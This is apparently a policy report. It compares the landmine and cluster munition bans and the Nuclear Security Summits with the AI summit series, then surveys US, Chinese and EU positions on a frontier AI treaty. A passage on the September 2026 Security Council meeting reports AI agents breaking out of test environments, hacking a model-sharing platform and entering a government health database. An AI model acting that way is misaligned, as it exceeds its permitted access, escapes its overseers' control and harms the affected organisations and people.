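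*How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) describes in detail what followed. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru formed the core group. Attendance rose from 49 states in Oslo to 68 in Lima and 138 in Vienna as developing countries joined, including many where bomblets were still killing people. A group of states, mostly American allies, wanted exemptions for modern weapons and legal protection for soldiers who fought alongside countries outside the treaty. Many developing countries opposed any exemptions.

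In Wellington in February 2008, the allies tried to write their proposals into the draft, but the chairman, Don MacKay of New Zealand, refused to negotiate on the text and put the proposals in a separate compendium. The draft went to the final conference in Dublin as the "basic proposal", with the compendium attached. Several allies complained about the process but still supported the Wellington Declaration, because under Ireland's rules for the Dublin conference, like Norway's in 1997, only states that had supported the declaration could participate fully.

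The *Final Document* (2008) of the Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions lists 107 participating states and 20 observers. The participants had to seek general agreement first and could then decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Ireland supplied the conference's secretary-general and staff, and paid to have the treaty translated into Arabic, Chinese and Russian. A host without the support of a UN secretariat has to arrange staff and translation itself.

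The conference's president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, told delegates at the start that they would adopt a convention by the end of the following week. They did so on 30 May 2008, after two compromises. One exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. The other, Article 21, lets members take part in joint operations with non-members that might use the banned weapons. Campaigners sharply criticised Article 21, but several NATO countries might not have signed without it.

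The United States refused to attend. One of its officials argued that a treaty could not solve the humanitarian problem unless all the major producers and users agreed to it. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia also stayed out. In November 2007, while the Oslo process was under way, the CCW's parties gave their experts a mandate to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. Borrie thinks they would probably not have agreed even to that without competition from Oslo. The CCW talks ended in 2011 without a protocol.

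### What campaigners and the Red Cross contributed

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, could criticise individual governments in public. The ICRC, which has to stay neutral between states, had military officers on its staff and better access to defence ministries. Maslen and Herby, who were in the ICRC's delegation in Oslo, considered the two roles complementary. At least four government delegations in Oslo, those of Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands, also included a representative of a campaign group.

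The ICRC influenced the landmine treaty's approach to verification. Some governments wanted an elaborate inspection system like those in disarmament treaties. The ICRC favoured as much verification as possible, but advised states not to let a dispute about it hold up the ban. It pointed out that most states had respected earlier weapons bans without being inspected. The treaty relies mainly on annual reports and allows fact-finding missions when members doubt another member's compliance.

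For cluster munitions, campaigners focused on whether the newer weapons were safer. Norwegian People's Aid, a Norwegian defence research institute and an independent bomb disposal expert studied the M85, a bomblet designed to destroy itself if it fails to explode. They used test results and surveys from Lebanon to show that it was too unreliable to exempt. Their report weakened the allies' case for exempting all weapons with self-destruct devices.

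On the day the Dublin conference opened, several retired British generals wrote to *The Times* urging the government to give up its remaining cluster munitions. The prime minister ordered a review two days later, and Britain agreed to give them all up before the conference ended. The letter mattered because the main argument for keeping the weapons was that soldiers needed them.

### Whether countries outside the treaties changed their behaviour

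In 2007, News On 6 reported Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch as saying that the major powers had stopped deploying landmines even though they had rejected the 1997 treaty banning them, and that civilian casualties had halved since that year. Goose was then campaigning for a ban on cluster munitions, so he had a reason to stress the treaty's success. The United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. Some of the restraint therefore came from a wider campaign against mines that was already under way, though the treaty strengthened it.

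The evidence of an effect on companies is stronger. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them and said that the political climate had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. The United States had not joined the convention, but many potential customers had, and others had become wary of the weapons.

These restraints have been weak in wartime. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023, and in November 2024 campaigners protested against its decision to supply antipersonnel mines as well (Human Rights Watch, *landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). A report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines found new mine use by Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025 (ABC News, *Global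 land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). This evidence suggests that the stigma influenced governments outside the treaties most when they had little need for the weapons.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have also withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. None of the five was listed among the states that endorsed the Brussels Declaration in June 1997, and Finland and Poland joined the treaty only in 2012. All five had long had more reason than most states to worry about a neighbour outside the treaty.

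A member can leave the landmine treaty on six months' notice, but the withdrawal does not take effect while that member is fighting a war. Finland and the others could leave because they were at peace. Ukraine was at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) describes as unlawful. The treaty still has 162 members, and three countries joined during the period covered by the campaign's latest report. But the ban has failed along Russia's border, where its members' armies most expect to fight.

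### The Nuclear Security Summits: pledges without a treaty

President Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Forty-seven countries attended the first summit, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, all of which stayed out of both weapons bans. Attending was easier for them because nobody was asking them to negotiate a treaty.

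The leaders issued non-binding communiqués, and many also made promises on behalf of their own countries, which diplomats called "house gifts". In 2010, for example, Ukraine promised to give up its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, and it had sent the last of it to Russia by the 2012 summit. Groups of countries also made joint promises, known as "gift baskets". In 2014, 35 countries promised to follow the security guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in their national rules. Russia, China, India and Pakistan were not among them, though China and India joined later.

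The summits also helped with an existing treaty. In 2005 the parties to a convention on protecting nuclear material had agreed to extend it beyond material in international transport to material that countries use, store and move at home. The amendment needed ratification by two thirds of the parties, and by the first summit it had fewer than half of those ratifications. Leaders promised to ratify it and reported on their progress at later summits. The United States ratified it in 2015, and the amendment entered into force in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

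Leaders never opened negotiations on a new treaty. A group of outside experts drafted a convention on nuclear security in 2015, but governments did not take it up. Russia boycotted the final summit, and Obama left office the following January. His successor did not want to continue the series. Officials from interested countries still meet, and the IAEA holds ministerial conferences, but leaders no longer hold regular summits where governments have to report whether they kept their promises.

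Obama did not set out to create a treaty process, so it would be unfair to call the summits a failed one. They led to the removal of dangerous material from several countries, faster than a new treaty probably would have. But they also show that frequent meetings of leaders do not turn into negotiations on their own, which matters to a government that wants binding rules.

### When a conference series becomes a negotiation

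| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear Security Summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | A treaty banning antipersonnel mines | A treaty banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" | Better protection of nuclear material |
| Who could take a full part | States that endorsed the treaty goal | States that endorsed the treaty goal | States that the host invited |
| Who prepared the text | Austria | The core group | Officials preparing the communiqués |
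| Deadline | Signature by the end of 1997 | Conclusion by the end of 2008 | Secure vulnerable material within four years |
| Largest military powers | Mostly absent | Mostly absent | Mostly present |
| Result | Treaty in under a year | Treaty in 15 months | Pledges and help for an existing treaty |

Both weapons processes became negotiations when governments had to endorse the goal of a treaty to keep a full role. Governments that disagreed with the goal had to decide whether to join anyway, and the hosts did not have to bargain with those that stayed away. At the nuclear summits, by contrast, every guest could take part fully without endorsing the goal of a treaty.

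The deadline worked for the weapons bans because it applied to a treaty and the hosts had booked a conference to adopt it. A deadline alone is not enough, since the nuclear summits had one too. Austria's complete draft also helped, because once other governments had it, they argued more about its clauses than about whether to have a treaty.

Three cases are too few to rank these factors. The hosts also had some luck, because the war in Lebanon and the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, a prominent campaigner against mines, drew attention to the weapons shortly before important meetings. But the hosts controlled the choice of goal, members, draft and date, and a government that wanted an AI treaty could make the same four choices.

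### Which conditions AI meets

A willing group of states could start an AI treaty process next year. Türkiye, which called for a UN convention in September 2026, could invite governments to a conference and ask them to endorse the goal of concluding a treaty by a set date. The AI summits held since 2023 have not required participants to do this. A new series of conferences would therefore have to start with a smaller group, or a future summit host would have to let only states that endorse the goal take part in the next stage.

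Finding a subject that suits the method would be harder. A country could benefit from giving up landmines whatever Russia or China did, because its own fields became safer. The victims, the minefields and many of the stockpiles were in countries that joined. But most countries have no frontier AI to give up, and their promises would not protect their people from American and Chinese systems.

Following the ICRC's advice on verification would also be risky. A member that secretly kept some landmines would endanger people near its own minefields or battlefields, but a laboratory that secretly built a dangerous AI system could endanger people in every country. Governments would therefore want to know that others were complying before they restrained their own companies. Inspectors can count and weigh the bomblets in a weapon, but they have no equally reliable way to measure what an AI system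 can do.

Stigma may not restrain AI companies either. Textron gave up a product that foreign governments were reluctant to buy, whereas AI companies sell products that customers in nearly every country want, and their governments regard the technology as essential to economic and military power. British generals could say that their army did not need cluster munitions, but few military leaders would say the same of advanced AI. Campaigners could persuade some researchers and investors to leave a company that pursued superintelligence, but others would probably replace them.

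The method suits bans on particular uses of AI much better. A government can forbid its police to use AI for mass surveillance, or make it a crime to produce sexual images of children with AI, and its own population benefits even if other countries do nothing. A group of 50 states could agree on common rules like these in a year or two. Companies that sell the same system everywhere might then apply the rules outside the group too, because maintaining separate versions costs money. Autonomous weapons are an intermediate case, because states can renounce them one at a time, but some would have armed neighbours that had not renounced them.

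A group that still wanted to limit frontier development could write a treaty that took effect only after the United States and China had ratified it. The group's members would not have to restrain themselves alone, but either power could keep the treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force because some of them have not ratified it.

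Such a treaty might nevertheless be worth drafting. Political opinion in Washington or Beijing could change quickly after a serious accident, and negotiations would move faster if a tested text already existed. A rival process can also push the major powers into talks they have been avoiding. In June 2007, four months after the Oslo Declaration, the United States announced that it now supported negotiations on cluster munitions in the CCW. It still opposed a ban, however, and may mainly have wanted to keep its allies from signing the treaty the Oslo group was writing.

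## What the AI summits have produced

Since November 2023 governments have held four summits on AI, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A fifth is due in Geneva in June 2027. In the texts they issued at these summits, governments have not proposed a new treaty or set up a body to draft one. In Seoul they set their only deadline on a matter of substance, which they did not meet.

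| Summit | Main government texts | Who joined | United States | China | Deadline for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | None, except to meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration and ministers' statement | 10 countries and the EU, then 27 countries and the EU | Signed both | Signed neither | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
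| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations at first | Signed | Signed | None |

### Bletchley Park: agreeing that there was a danger

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted governments to discuss the risks of frontier AI before the systems became much more capable. He invited fewer than 30 countries, along with the leading companies and some researchers and campaign groups. He left out Russia but included China, despite objections from members of his own party.

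In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ between countries. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI. The declaration gave later negotiators an agreed description of the danger, supported by both the United States and China, but it did not require any government to change anything.

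The practical results came mostly from side agreements. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that governments should help test new models before and after their release. Britain and the United States each announced a national AI safety institute to do this work. Sunak also announced that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, would lead an international report on the state of the science.

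### Seoul: thresholds and company promises

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit six months later. The Koreans kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video and adopted the Seoul Declaration, and ministers from a larger group met in person the next day.

The ministers came closer to the substance of a treaty than participants at any other summit. They agreed to work out thresholds above which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples were a model that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Any treaty limiting frontier AI would need such thresholds, so agreed proposals would have given negotiators a starting point.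 China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable, how it would test for them and what it would do about them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu AI of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, as well as most of the leading American companies.

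That promise is stronger than anything governments have accepted at a summit. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and the commitments include no penalty for a company that breaks them.

### Paris: investment and two refusals

President Emmanuel Macron wanted to use the Paris summit to promote France and Europe as places to build AI. He made India co-chair, and more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. France organised the preparations around five themes. Safety came under only one of them, trust, and the others were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Velasco and colleagues, writing shortly before the summit, thought such a wide agenda could draw the summit series into broader disputes, such as those over social media, and make cooperation harder.

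In the final statement, governments gave priority to wider access to AI, its effects on jobs and its energy use. On frontier safety, they said only that they "note the voluntary commitments" made at earlier summits, and they did not mention the thresholds.

The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned other governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It would have been difficult to satisfy both governments with the same changes.

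Much of what followed was new funding. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI infrastructure, and the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. Governments, foundations and companies started Current AI, a fund for AI projects in the public interest, with $400 million. The summit also helped an existing treaty a little, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Canada and Japan signed during the event.

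### New Delhi: access and adoption

India held the first AI summit in a developing country and organised it around "people, planet and progress". Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government wanted to show that poorer countries could build and use AI instead of only worrying about it. Organisations from developing countries took part on a larger scale than at any earlier summit, according to *Collective Stewardship* (2026). The Global Network Initiative, which promotes human rights in the technology industry, published it as an account of its workshop on the summits.

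In the New Delhi Declaration, governments supported several voluntary projects, including a charter on spreading access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses that other countries could copy, and a network of scientific institutions. The declaration also covers security, mainly through voluntary measures led by industry. This approach made it acceptable to the United States. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

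The companies' promises changed too. In Seoul they had promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous. In New Delhi a group that included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Indian developers promised to publish anonymised information on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. Both promises are worthwhile, particularly for a country with 22 officially recognised languages, but neither addresses severe risks. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, together announced about $210 billion of investment.

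This shift towards access gave more countries a reason to come. Most of the 88 signatories have no frontier laboratory, and many had not been invited to Bletchley Park. But the shift also meant that the only regular meeting of leaders created to discuss frontier AI now spent most of its time on other subjects.

### Frontier safety returns outside the series

In November 2026 Macron returned to the Seoul agenda at a separate meeting in Paris. He invited governments, companies and researchers to discuss the safety of the most advanced models, in person and by video. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) describes the meeting as a continuation of the leaders' session with AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian. The leaders of eight countries joined him, as did the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD.

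The declaration is more specific than most of the summit texts. The full version, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three parts:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
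- Developers will disclose known risks and put in place ways to shut models down, "including during training and internal use".
- All three groups will share information about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers safe channels.

Signatories also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This could matter if those authorities adopt strict standards, but the signatories set no common limit themselves. They gave no date for the evaluation framework and said only that they would explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

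Government.nl lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, with the Japanese developer Sakana AI as the tenth. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The newer text has stronger wording than the Seoul commitments, which Google and Meta had signed, but it covers less of the industry.

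### Which promises were kept

The summits have produced statements by governments, voluntary promises by companies, and tasks given to a named person or institution. Of the three, the tasks have the best record.

Bengio's team published an interim report just before the Seoul summit, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. About 100 experts worked on each full edition, with advisers from some 30 countries, and the British government provided the staff. The second edition went ahead even though the United States, which had backed the first, declined to back it, according to what Bengio told TIME.

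The network of safety institutes has also lasted. Governments promised in Seoul to link their institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Velasco and colleagues list its members as nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU's AI Office. The members have tested models together to see whether they get comparable results. Inspectors under any future treaty would also need their results to be comparable.

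The network's position has become less secure, however. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The testing continues under the new names, and the change may have made it easier for the United States to stay. China was not a founding member, and Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China might feel excluded and take less part.

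Companies have kept their promises unevenly. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to new models before release, despite having agreed to do so at Bletchley Park. Access improved late that year, when the British and American institutes tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before their release.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Some had published only days before the summit, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, had issued only a draft. The deadline encouraged several companies to write policies they had not had before, but eight signatories missed it and faced no consequence under the commitments.

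It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company might reasonably want that freedom, but it would be most likely to use it under competitive pressure, which is when the Seoul promise matters most.

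Some of these promises have since influenced binding rules. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. A legislature can therefore make a voluntary text the basis for an obligation, though in this case the obligation covers only models on the EU market.

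Government statements are the hardest to assess because most contain no commitment that a government could clearly fail to meet. The thresholds were an exception. Ministers had hoped to have proposals by February 2025, but the Paris statement contained none. No later host has revived the work, and companies still decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

Nobody keeps an official record of the commitments made at the summits. Participants in the workshop that the Global Network Initiative helped organise in May 2026 asked for a public register that gives each commitment a named owner and a timetable. They also asked for reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. Participants from Asia asked whether anyone would carry the New Delhi commitments forward to Geneva. A register would cost very little, and it would have made it harder to overlook that the thresholds had disappeared.

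### How hosts run the series

The summit series has no charter, membership or permanent secretariat. The host decides whom to invite, sets the agenda, leads the drafting and pays for most of the event. By comparison, the UN's Global Dialogue has a joint secretariat drawn from four UN bodies, according to the United Nations (2026).

Countries become hosts by volunteering. Switzerland's offer began with a minister, Albert Rösti, who said during the Paris summit that hosting would benefit Swiss universities and companies (Swissinfo, *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*). Four months later, the government announced that it intended to host (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). By January 2026 it had secured the funding and completed its preparations with India, but the final decision was still to come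 at the New Delhi summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). President Guy Parmelin announced the decision there in front of Modi and other leaders.

This arrangement gives hosts a strong reason to make an effort. A prime minister who has put his name to a summit will phone other leaders to get them to attend, and Velasco and colleagues think officials can use the publicity to obtain promises. But a host has little reason to finish the previous host's work. Britain and South Korea cared about thresholds, while France and India had other priorities.

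Summits have also become less frequent. The Seoul summit took place six months after Bletchley Park, but Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi. That is a long time in a field where companies release new models every few months.

### The plan to make the series permanent

*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, written just before the Paris summit, is the most detailed proposal for reform. Its 30 authors include researchers at Chinese institutes, Western universities and Google DeepMind, though not all endorse every recommendation. The paper also draws on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits.

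They would divide the series into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of countries would set the agenda and deal only with the governance of advanced AI, with the leading companies probably attending as observers. Countries would qualify for the core group through their AI capabilities, the developers in their jurisdiction, their experts or their regulation. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover the use of AI in the public interest, with the current host setting the agenda.

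A troika of successive hosts, like the G20's, would work together on a multi-year plan. A small standing team would serve each summit alongside staff appointed by the host. Leaders would still meet every year, and ministers and technical experts would meet in between to check progress. Core countries would bid to host and vote on the bids two years ahead, and the summit would move between regions. The organisers would stay in regular contact with the UN and the network of safety institutes.

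The weakest part of the plan is probably its membership. Track 1 would include 15 countries and the EU. None of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America, so the core group would be less representative than the first summit, where Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all signed the Bletchley Declaration. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that frameworks written without most developing countries may widen existing inequalities and suit local conditions badly. Velasco and colleagues counter that a small group can reach agreement more easily and that poorer countries already have a voice in other institutions. As with the G7 and G20, this argument is more convincing for frontier models than for rules that every country would have to apply.

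Governments have adopted some of the easier parts of the plan, without formally accepting the plan itself:

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two tracks, one for a core group | Not adopted |
| Three successive hosts working together | Partly: India co-chaired the Paris summit, Switzerland prepared with India, and it expects to work with the United Arab Emirates |
| Small standing team | Not adopted |
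| Annual summits with official meetings in between | Not adopted: Geneva will follow New Delhi by 16 months, with open consultations beforehand |
| Hosts chosen two years ahead by vote | Partly: the 2028 host was known in February 2026, but hosts still volunteer |
| Regular contact with the UN | Informal |

Switzerland isn't on the authors' list of likely core members. Under their plan it would not have been eligible to host the next summit.

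### What Switzerland plans for 2027

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN particle physics laboratory near Geneva until 2025, is leading the preparations.

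The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says the government wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that will last beyond the event. It does not list a treaty or a negotiating mandate among the aims. It puts the cost of the main event at about six million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

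The Swiss are consulting widely. One online consultation received 55 submissions, and its organisers sent their findings to the government in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. A series of public events called "Road to Geneva" will run until the summit. These consultations will give the Swiss many ideas, but they do not involve negotiation between governments, so they are a poor substitute for the meetings of ministers and experts that Velasco and colleagues recommended.

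Swiss officials told the workshop in May 2026 that they wanted to provide continuity and were considering how to institutionalise the summits without duplicating the UN's Dialogue. Rösti announced the Swiss summit's date at the first Dialogue in July. There he said Switzerland wanted to include developing countries and to connect the bodies that write rules more closely with science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

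The link to the UN is otherwise mostly one of timing. The second Dialogue will meet in New York seven weeks before the Geneva summit, and the General Assembly session that will review the Global Digital Compact opens about three months after it. Leaders in Geneva could therefore support an idea that had failed to win consensus in New York, and its sponsors could take it to the Assembly in the autumn. The Swiss have not said they want to use the summit this way.

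They seem to prefer a collection of rules to one general treaty. Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, compares AI with engines, which countries govern through thousands of separate standards and laws for aircraft, cars, factories and drivers. He expects "no one single institution and no one single instrument" to be enough for AI. Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, is not opposed to treaties, having chaired the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention. He expects many more binding and non-binding texts to follow it, most for particular sectors.

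The comparison works well for medical software or self-driving cars, but less well for a frontier model that a company uses internally, because no sector regulator is responsible for it. Aircraft and cars also became safer partly because engineers could study crashes and correct the designs, which may not be possible after the most serious AI accidents.

The Geneva summit might do most for treaty-making by advancing the convention Schneider negotiated, which still needs ratifications from Council of Europe states such as Switzerland. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify it but needs parliament's approval, which it is unlikely to have by June 2027. The government could still ask the other signatories to bring a ratification date to Geneva, as leaders did for a nuclear security treaty between 2010 and 2016.

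Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. The Swiss officials at the May workshop said Japan has expressed interest in hosting a later one.

### Whether informality helped

The main argument for the loose format is that the United States and China keep attending. Both have sent delegations to all four summits, through a change of American president and several rounds of restrictions on chip exports. Velasco and colleagues credit the flexible format with high-level political engagement and warn that more formal rules could deter countries from taking part. American conduct in February 2026 supports their view. The United States voted against appointing the UN's Scientific Panel and then signed the New Delhi Declaration, apparently objecting less to discussing AI with other governments than to institutions that might later gain power over it.

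Attendance has brought only limited agreement, though. The only declarations that both the United States and China have signed are those from Bletchley and New Delhi, neither of which required them to change their policies. China did not join the Seoul text on thresholds, and the United States rejected the Paris statement even though it was mild. The summit format may also deserve less credit for attendance than it gets, because the Biden administration supported international work on AI safety and would probably have attended a more formal meeting in 2023 or 2024.

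Critics can point to the thresholds as evidence that the summits' informality prevented firmer results. Ministers from 27 countries had agreed on a useful task, but the next host was free to ignore it and there was no secretariat to follow up. A secretariat would probably have prepared at least a paper for the Paris summit.

A more formal series of summits might not have produced a treaty. Canada's landmine process, like the AI summits, had no charter or permanent secretariat, but Canada made a treaty the goal. No AI summit host has done so. Britain wanted recognition of the risks, France wanted investment and India wanted access, and each got much of what it wanted.

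Some of the proposed reforms could make treaty talks harder to start. At present, one willing host could put a negotiating mandate on the agenda and invite only governments prepared to discuss it. Under the plan by Velasco and colleagues, the core group, which would include the United States and China, would set the agenda for advanced AI. If that group worked by consensus, either country could keep a treaty off the agenda before the host sent invitations.

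## What the United States, China and the European Union would have to agree to

The United States and China could each make a treaty on frontier AI largely ineffective by staying out of it, whichever forum opened the talks. The EU could not, but its 27 members hold about one seventh of the votes in the General Assembly. It also has a general AI law and has ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI. None of the three has publicly proposed a mandate for a global AI treaty.

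### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

In September 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI on the 23rd. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI was making dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. On that reasoning, frontier AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international security.

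Ministers had recent incidents to discuss. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. OpenAI said this had happened in June during internal training and evaluation, and that it had no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

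These incidents did not bring the United States and China closer on who should make the rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation, China's ambassador responded from the opposite position. Neither government had to change its position, because the meeting was a briefing, where members make statements and do not need to agree on a text.

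### The United States: voluntary rules and chosen partners

Kratsios objected to what dialogue might lead to. His government still takes part in international talks on AI, and it prefers voluntary commitments, direct talks with China and groups of partners it chooses.

US domestic policy follows the same pattern. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. A treaty that required governments to license frontier models would therefore oblige the United States to reverse its domestic policy as well as its diplomacy.

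The main American initiative abroad is Pax Silica, a State Department project to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Its founding declaration of December 2025 is not binding. After a second summit in June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. At that summit the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The members of both groups have promised to help build the AI industry but have not agreed to restrain it.

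Some members of Congress want stricter rules. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making developers submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release. An earlier bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, would have directed officials to seek an alliance with like-minded governments on AI standards. Neither bill would open treaty talks, but a compulsory testing law would strengthen American negotiators' position, because they could ask other countries to match rules American companies already followed.

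### China: the UN, and an organisation of its own

China has called for UN-centred rules since at least October 2023, when it backed discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi Jinping asked for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. When a reporter asked in November about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common property of humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

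China has also been building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at the Shanghai conference a year later. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, so its purpose seems closer to access and development than to limits on dangerous systems.

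The founders did not wait for the General Assembly to authorise the organisation. China evidently accepts that a group of willing states can create an AI institution by agreement among themselves, even though it says the UN should be at the centre. Members could later ask the organisation to host treaty talks, but the United States would be very unlikely to negotiate there.

It is hard to tell how much China would accept in a binding treaty. China risks little by supporting UN rules while the United States is blocking them. It has been more cautious when negotiations were closer. It did not sign the Seoul statement on risk thresholds in 2024, and in October 2026 it abstained on the call to negotiate about autonomous weapons. Its general statements in favour of rules are therefore weak evidence that it would let outsiders inspect a Chinese laboratory.

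### The European Union: binding law, but cautious about new mandates

The EU supports the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, and its member states voted against Russia's November 2026 draft on them mainly because it departed from an agreed process. Tanner and colleagues report that at the first Dialogue in July, Roberto Viola of the European Commission said governments needed an independent scientific assessment they could trust and cautioned them against competing to have the weakest rules. For binding obligations, the EU has so far relied on its own AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention rather than the UN.

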